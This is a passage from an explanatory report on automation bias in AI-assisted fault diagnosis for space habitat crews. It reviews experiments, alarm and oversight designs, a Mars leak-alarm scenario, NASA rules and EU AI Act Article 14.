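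Selva suspects that the chart is as good as Daphne for simple or recurring faults, and perhaps faster, and that an assistant would be more useful for complex or unknown ones. That is plausible, but the HERA result doesn't test it, and an assistant that relies on a database of known faults may be least reliable on unknown ones. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) describes a campaign of four missions with 16 participants. Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four, perhaps because its count includes a second HERA study that Selva mentioned.

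Josan also used a standard survey to compare how much people trusted Daphne. The average score was 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for HERA participants working alone and 30.6 when they worked as a crew. The 4.7-point difference between the laboratory and the people working alone in HERA is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Selva also reported no significant difference in trust between the two groups. He did notice that a couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant to use the assistant. At least one of them was the mission commander and wanted to keep control.

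Dutta, Josan and colleagues report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that Daphne's speech recognition worked much worse in HERA, a realistic habitat, than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. Crew members also needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were busy with equipment. The researchers dropped the language interface for the HERA campaign, so the campaign didn't test how a crew responds to an assistant that explains a fault in conversation.

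That version of Daphne also could not take in the crew's observations. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor, a crew member could look at the filter but could not add the result to Daphne's diagnosis. The crew therefore had to combine the readings with their observations themselves, though the inspection remained an independent check.

### When Daphne was wrong

Neither the first laboratory experiment nor the HERA experiment tested automation bias. Selva said the researchers did not vary Daphne's accuracy and that it "pretty much always provided the right answer". Participants therefore had almost no wrong advice to follow, and their growing trust was a reasonable response to a system that was almost always right.

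In a later laboratory experiment that did include less accurate advice, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, whose assistants had high, medium or low accuracy. Accuracy significantly affected how well people diagnosed faults, their workload and their confidence in their answers, but not their trust or situational awareness.

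The effect of an assistant's accuracy on people's diagnoses does not show how often they followed bad advice. Suppose one person accepts every diagnosis the assistant gives, while another accepts only the correct ones and solves half of the remaining faults alone. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the first person would diagnose 90% of faults correctly and the second 95%. With one that is right 60% of the time, they would get 60% and 80%. Both do worse with the less accurate assistant, although only the first follows its wrong advice.

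The finding about trust would be troubling if it held up, because people who trust a poor assistant as much as a good one have no reason to check the poor one more often. But with about ten people per group, the experiment could detect only a large difference in trust. Selva also said that in later studies he could see trust rise and fall as Daphne got diagnoses right or wrong. Both observations could be true if trust drops after each error and then recovers, since a group's average score would not show these changes.

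### Experts and wrong AI advice

The 2026 pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is more informative about wrong advice from a modern AI system, although nobody was in danger. The 28 experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit both times.

With the AI, the experts performed better overall, and time pressure harmed their performance less than when they worked alone. But wrong advice overturned a correct answer about 7% of the time, and these errors were larger under the time limit because the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates.

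Across all the images, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Giving the AI a lot of weight was sensible because it helped on average, but doing so caused harm on the images where the AI was wrong. Some of the 7% might also have occurred without the AI, because people who estimate a percentage twice, two weeks apart, sometimes replace a good answer with a worse one. No group repeated the task unaided.

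Experts with more professional experience or more confidence when working alone depended less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using the AI depended on it more. An operator's confidence in a decision made with an AI may therefore come partly from the AI, so a commander who asks "Are you sure?" may not be getting an independent check on the AI's answer.

Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. In that experiment, at least, the harm seems to have come from the bad advice itself rather than from special deference to machines.

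*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data, and reports that many found automation bias while others found little or none. The results conflict even among studies in which the system suggested a single answer for an expert to accept or reject.

Expertise on a realistic task could explain some of the negative results. Ziadeh and Knoche say that experts in a field can often reach a decision from the raw data, so they depend less on the AI's explanation of its recommendation. The HERA crews may have been in a similar position, because they had a chart that led them from the readings to a diagnosis. But according to Ziadeh and Knoche's table, one of the studies they cite for finding little or no bias used neither the system's intended users nor a task in its real context,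 so expertise and realism can't account for the whole disagreement. They also cite that study as evidence that overloaded users do show automation bias.

### From these experiments to a habitat

The best-supported, though limited, finding for a crew in a habitat is that trained people who already had a good emergency chart did not resolve familiar faults significantly faster with Daphne. The HERA researchers measured this directly over many weeks of isolation, but everyone knew the air was safe.

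The same people would probably follow a wrong diagnosis from an AI, but this is an inference from two studies. In the pathology experiment, experts moved towards wrong estimates, and in AutoCAMS, students accepted false diagnoses from a simulated life-support aid. The pathologists had no instrument to show them the correct percentage, whereas a crew may have a gauge or a filter to inspect. A crew could therefore do better, but only if its members have time to look and the evidence is independent.

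Shin's results make it likely that some language models would leave out a second hazard if a habitat crew asked a narrow question. They don't show how much danger the crew would be in, which depends on what else would reveal the hazard. A conventional smoke alarm would still sound while an assistant was discussing a cooling fault. A slow rise in a gas that has no alarm of its own would be more dangerous, because the assistant might be the only system able to report it.

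The emergency chart would be a weak safeguard against a faulty sensor. It starts from the same readings as Daphne, so if a sensor wrongly shows high carbon dioxide, both can lead the crew to the same unnecessary repair.

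## Which designs and rules keep human judgement engaged when time is short?

A crew that suspects a faulty sensor needs an independent check, and time to make it. Nearly every measure against automation bias uses up some of that time, so which measures a crew can use depends on how long it has. If cabin pressure is falling by 20 millimetres of mercury per minute, it drops 10 millimetres while a screen holds the crew for 30 seconds with a question. At 1 millimetre per minute, it drops only half a millimetre in that time.

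### When there are only seconds

A crew with only seconds to act can't check an alarm properly, but it can take a reversible protective step, such as putting on masks or moving to another section, and then investigate from safety. In 2015 the space station's astronauts waited in the Russian segment while engineers worked out that there was no ammonia leak. Under the cost-loss model, acting first is the better choice when the step does little harm and the hazard could kill. It also makes automation bias less dangerous, because the crew can obey the alarm without believing it. If even reaching a hatch would take too long, software has to close a valve by itself, and the crew then uses its judgement to decide whether to reopen it.

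The main drawback of acting first is interruption. With 13 false alarms in six months, each taking 20 minutes from every member of a crew of four, the crew would lose about 17 hours of work in total. The measure fails if the shelter is exposed to the same hazard or if closing a hatch traps someone. People who have just run for safety may also take their haste as a sign that the danger is real. Experiments on automation bias have mostly asked participants to diagnose faults rather than escape from them, so the support for acting first comes from the arithmetic and from cases like the one in 2015.

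A graded alarm, which has one signal for a possible hazard and another for a probable one, adds almost no delay. In a 2014 experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and ordinary alarms while participants also did a second task. With the graded alarm, participants trusted the system more, complied more with its alarms and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check the raw data. The option to check harmed performance on the second task only with the ordinary alarm.

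On the invented station, 99 of about 1,100 alarms in a million days are real. Suppose engineers split them so that "probable leak" covers 90 real leaks and 50 false alarms, while "possible leak" covers 9 real leaks and 950 false alarms. About 64% of "probable leak" alarms would be real, compared with about 0.9% of "possible leak" alarms. Both figures are far above the 0.01% limit for sheltering, so the crew should shelter either way. The grades help the crew decide later whether to abandon the station, because only "probable leak" passes the 20% limit for doing so. But a crew that came to treat "possible leak" as permission not to shelter would ignore 9 of every 99 detected leaks. The grades can also be wrong if the system that assigns them is badly calibrated.

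### When there are minutes

If the crew has a few minutes, they can compare the alert with other evidence. The display should show the readings behind the alert, their recent history and the sensor that produced each one, beside a reading from an independent channel. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study by Kupfer and co-workers in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. People who saw a single matching score checked the AI's recommendations less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. The single-score group's decisions were no worse, though, so the study is evidence only that detailed displays get people to check recommendations more.

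Checking an instrument takes a few seconds, or several minutes if the needle moves slowly, and the AutoCAMS results suggest that people can open a reading without taking it in. A reading beside the alert also doesn't help if the alert never comes. In 2024 experiments by Matzen and co-workers, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, users found it harder to notice targets that an AI had missed than to notice its false alarms. The independent channel therefore needs its own alarm, such as a bell set off by a mechanical pressure switch. But if each alarm sounds falsely on 1 day in 1,000, and for unrelated reasons, adding the second one roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

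The crew can also commit to a judgement before seeing the computer's. In 2021 Buçinca and co-workers tested this idea on 199 people choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. The researchers delayed the AI's advice, gave it only on request, or asked for a first decision before showing it. According to Romeo and Conti, these three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than adding an explanation or an uncertainty estimate, and people performed about equally well when the advice was right. But participants found the three methods more demanding and liked them less. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Nobody knows how much a crew just woken by an alarm would benefit.

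Committing first can also cause errors. When Cabitza and co-workers had radiologists and cardiologists judge cases before seeing an AI's advice, some clung to their first answer when the AI disagreed. Others later trusted the AI too much because it had agreed with them. Showing the advice first improved diagnostic accuracy, but it also made the AI sway the doctors more when it was wrong. A crew should therefore commit first only when following bad advice would be much worse than rejecting some good advice, such as when deciding whether to abandon a module.

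When people get time to think also matters. Cao and co-workers found in 2023 that people moved further towards an AI's suggestion if they had little time after seeing it, and trusted their own judgement more if they had longer to study the problem beforehand. In a leak, a crew can spare that time only after reaching shelter, so a request for a judgement should never appear before the instruction to move.

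A second person helps only if they have a separate job. Skitka's pairs of students missed as many unannounced events as students working alone. Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear plant safety reviews, that each team member may assume someone else has checked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found the same risk in a hiring process with two official overseers, which they examined in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. One remedy is to assign one person to look for evidence against the alarm or diagnosis and report it before the crew does anything irreversible.

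A checker assigned to disagree may only act out the disagreement. Nemeth and co-workers found in 2001 that a person playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking in a group than someone who really disagreed. A checker who must read particular instruments has less need to act. The job takes one person away from other work for several minutes, which may be too long for a crew of two. The checker also needs authority to delay an irreversible step while there is still time, because the check fails if the commander can ignore it.

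Researchers disagree about whether holding people accountable makes them check. Stein accepts earlier evidence that people who feel personally accountable make fewer errors, and adds that merely having to follow procedure did not have the same effect. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support, because emphasising responsibility did not make Kupfer's participants check more. The findings are compatible if telling people they are responsible doesn't make them feel responsible. It would make sense to hold the crew member who checks an alarm accountable for reading the gauges, not for whether the alarm turns out to be real.

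### When there are hours

Explanations are most useful when there is time to test them. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of people working with AI and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. In a 2023 study of 92 radiologists, maps highlighting the suspicious parts of a mammogram improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the maps tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

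Changing the amount of detail in explanations is not a reliable fix. Cecil and co-workers found that complex explanations added to people's mental load, while Jacobs and co-workers found that very simple ones misled psychiatrists most when the AI was wrong. Neither several kinds of explanation nor feedback meant to correct people's level of trust helped them spot errors.

Stein describes a randomised study of US clinicians in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

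Vasconcelos and co-workers found an exception in 2023, in experiments where 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations could reduce overreliance when they made a difficult answer easier to check. If a leak alarm comes with the explanation "repeated heating has worn the hatch seal", a sleepy crew cannot quickly check it. They can check "If the leak is in the laboratory, its gauge will fall by two marks in the next three minutes", because they know what to look at and what result would prove the AI wrong.

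When hours are available, someone who hasn't seen the AI's diagnosis can work through the raw readings independently. This may take a tired person an hour, and it helps only if they still know how to diagnose a fault by hand. Stein points out that slower decisions have their own dangers, because reviewers get used to a tool that is usually right, lose skills they no longer practise, and may write reports that repeat the AI's reasoning without examining it. He recommends structured independent verification and regular exercises in reviewing evidence by hand.

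### Practice and test hazards

Operators practise before an emergency, so practice can help even when they have only seconds to respond. The AutoCAMS experiments suggest that it should include both missed faults and false diagnoses. Stein reports that in aviation, too, deliberate automation failures during training reduced automation bias more than warnings about possible failures did, although neither eliminated it.

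The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses may matter too. In a 2022 study by Nourani and co-workers, which Romeo and Conti review, 116 people used an intelligent system and saw either its strengths or its weaknesses first. People who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, who underestimated what it could do. Early failures could also leave experts with a lasting distrust. Trainers could therefore show failures early and follow them with enough correct results to give a fair impression. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, so a crew on a long mission would need refresher drills, each taking everyone on board perhaps an hour.

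Airport screeners practise during real work. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and when the screener responds, a message reveals that it was a test. This counters people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured in 2005 with volunteers searching cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Inserted images make threats appear more often and give supervisors a miss rate for each screener.

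On a spacecraft, software could add a slow, simulated fall to the pressure display once a week, without sounding the alarm, and record whether anyone noticed. The danger is that the crew would soon assume any fall in pressure was a test. In six months they would see 26 simulated leaks, while the expected number of real ones, if leaks occur on 1 day in 10,000, is about 0.02. Any fall would therefore be over a thousand times as likely to be a test as a leak. A screener can press a button and learn in about a second whether something was a test. A crew would need an equally quick answer, and the software would have to cancel the test at once if the real pressure changed. Nobody should insert tests into the evacuation alarm itself outside an announced drill, because every test would be one more false alarm.

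### One leak alarm, far from Earth

Suppose four people live in a habitat on Mars with a laboratory and living quarters, joined by a hatch. Either section can support all four for a day. The quarters also hold the spacesuits and the door to a pressurised rover. An answer from Earth takes at least 40 minutes. Two mechanical gauges, one connected to each section, are on the quarters' side of the hatch and have a mark every 5 millimetres. An AI system diagnoses faults using the computer's own sensors.

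At three in the morning, those sensors show the laboratory's pressure falling from 760 millimetres of mercury by 4 millimetres per minute. If people must leave a section before its pressure reaches 490 millimetres, they have about 67 minutes to get out of the laboratory.

| Time after the alarm | What the display shows | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | "Laboratory pressure falling 4 mm per minute. Probable leak. Go to quarters." It also shows the 67 minutes remaining, but no diagnosis | Everyone goes to the quarters |
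| 90 seconds | A checklist of four names | The commander counts heads and closes the hatch |
| 2 minutes | Raw pressure, temperature and gas flow over the past hour, with the name of each sensor; the computer shuts off the gas supply to both sections | The checker reads both mechanical gauges and writes the figures down |
| 5 minutes | "Leak, no leak, or cannot tell?" | The checker reads the gauges again, and the checker and commander answer separately |
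| 6 minutes | The AI's diagnosis, the readings it used, and a result that would contradict it | The checker gives the best evidence against the diagnosis |
| 8 minutes | The limits for staying, returning and leaving the habitat | The commander decides, and the checker may hold up any irreversible step while time allows |
| 40 minutes or more | The answer from Earth | The crew compares it with its own notes |

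Closing the hatch protects the crew and tests the alarm. If the laboratory is leaking at the displayed rate, its gauge will drop by 12 millimetres, or more than two marks, in the three minutes between readings, while the gauge for the quarters holds steady. If both gauges hold steady, a faulty sensor becomes much more likely. If both fall, the quarters may be leaking too, and the crew should put on spacesuits. Shutting off the gas supply keeps a regulator from hiding a leak, and the temperature record helps the crew rule out cooling as the cause of a pressure drop.

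With a leak of 1 millimetre per minute, the needle would move only 3 millimetres between readings, so the right answer would be "cannot tell". The crew would then lose little by waiting another ten minutes in the quarters, and shouldn't go back to bed after a single normal reading.

A leak of 60 millimetres per minute would leave only four and a half minutes. The first two steps are the same, and the crew still does everything that requires thought behind the closed hatch. A missing crew member makes the decision harder. Someone can go back and search with the hatch open at 4 millimetres per minute, but at 60 a search might kill more people than it saves. The crew should agree on a rule for this before the mission, because nobody will reason well about it in 90 seconds.

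The sequence would fail if the hatch seal leaked, if smoke had reached the quarters, or if a single power failure cut both the alarm and the displays. With a torch, the crew could still read the mechanical gauges in the dark. The design as a whole is also untested. Researchers tried its measures separately, mostly on students, clinicians and online volunteers who would not be harmed by a wrong answer.

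### NASA's rules on alerts and overrides

NASA's human-rating requirements, which a spacecraft must meet before carrying the agency's astronauts, support parts of this design. The spacecraft must detect and announce faults that affect critical systems or the crew's health. Functions whose loss would be catastrophic must work without help from Earth. The crew must also be able to override actions by higher-level software, such as an automatic abort or change of mode, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe.

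That last condition is sensible, because an override can be as irreversible as an evacuation. But it means designers decide beforehand which automatic actions a crew can safely stop. The right to override is also of little use to a commander whose only pressure reading comes from the sensor that triggers the alarm.

The International Space Station sorts its alerts into classes such as emergency, warning and caution. Fire, rapid loss of pressure and toxic air are the emergencies. The classes indicate how bad the hazard would be and how quickly the crew should respond, but not how likely the hazard is to be real. An emergency alarm with a 9% chance of being right sounds the same as one with a 90% chance. A likelihood grade would give the crew that information, but it should affect only what they do after taking shelter, not whether they take shelter.

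### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 of the AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system.

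These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original general date as 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

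The habitat's AI would probably not be covered even then. An AI system can qualify as high-risk through its role in critical infrastructure, for which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. The nearest example is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It resembles a leak alarm, but it qualifies because of where it is used. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

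The other route is through regulated products. According to the European Commission's page *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Those laws cover products such as machinery, lifts and medical devices, and none appears to cover spacecraft as such. The Act also exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to a pre-amendment copy on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website. The habitat's pressure threshold would be exempt for a further reason, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not software that only follows rules written by people.

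A space agency could still adopt Article 14 voluntarily. Most of its list would be useful on the habitat, but the provision on awareness would do little by itself. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after an explanation of automation bias, but no fewer omission errors. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in the simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act emphasises providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could fully explain automation bias to the habitat's crew and still leave them without an independent gauge.

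Article 14 has one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are important because Skitka's pairs gained little from working side by side. But they would still give little protection if both people looked at the same misleading image.

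### Can people do the oversight that rules demand?

Rules like these assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes when assigned to do so. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that required human oversight and argued in 2022 that people are often unable to do what such policies require. He also argued that the policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable because a human is nominally in charge. That person may also be blamed for a failure she had no realistic chance of preventing.

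Green's argument fits the Tornado shootdown and Bainbridge's point about operators who must check a computer that outperforms them. If Green is right, requiring someone to check and approve each alert could make a habitat less safe than admitting that nobody can do this and building a better alarm.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this, including that oversight can be an illusion. Their paper came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. They argue that oversight can work if an organisation creates the conditions for it, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Overseers need relevant information, and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the skill and authority to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available.

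The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information to judge whether they should. On the habitat, the mechanical gauges give the crew information, the hatch lets them intervene, and drills teach them to interpret what they see. Without the gauges, the checker would have nothing to check the warning against.

Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. An operator corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns over weeks and may retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. This answers part of Green's objection, because the operator is no longer the only safeguard. The layers also suit a crew far from Earth. Engineers on the ground can't help during the first minutes of a leak, but even with a 40-minute delay they can search a month of records and find that a sensor drifts whenever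 the laboratory cools.

Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found unclear responsibilities and hidden dependencies. They did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors, so their reply is stronger as a plan than as evidence. They also concede that real-time oversight may be impossible when many AI agents interact, and that designers may have to set limits on what those agents can do before the system is switched on.

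An agency could test the habitat's procedure more directly by running the leak drill with a wrong diagnosis from the AI. One group of crews would have the checker and the gauges, a second would not, and a third would work without the AI. Four astronauts on Mars could never run enough drills for a reliable comparison, so most of the testing would have to happen on Earth before they left.
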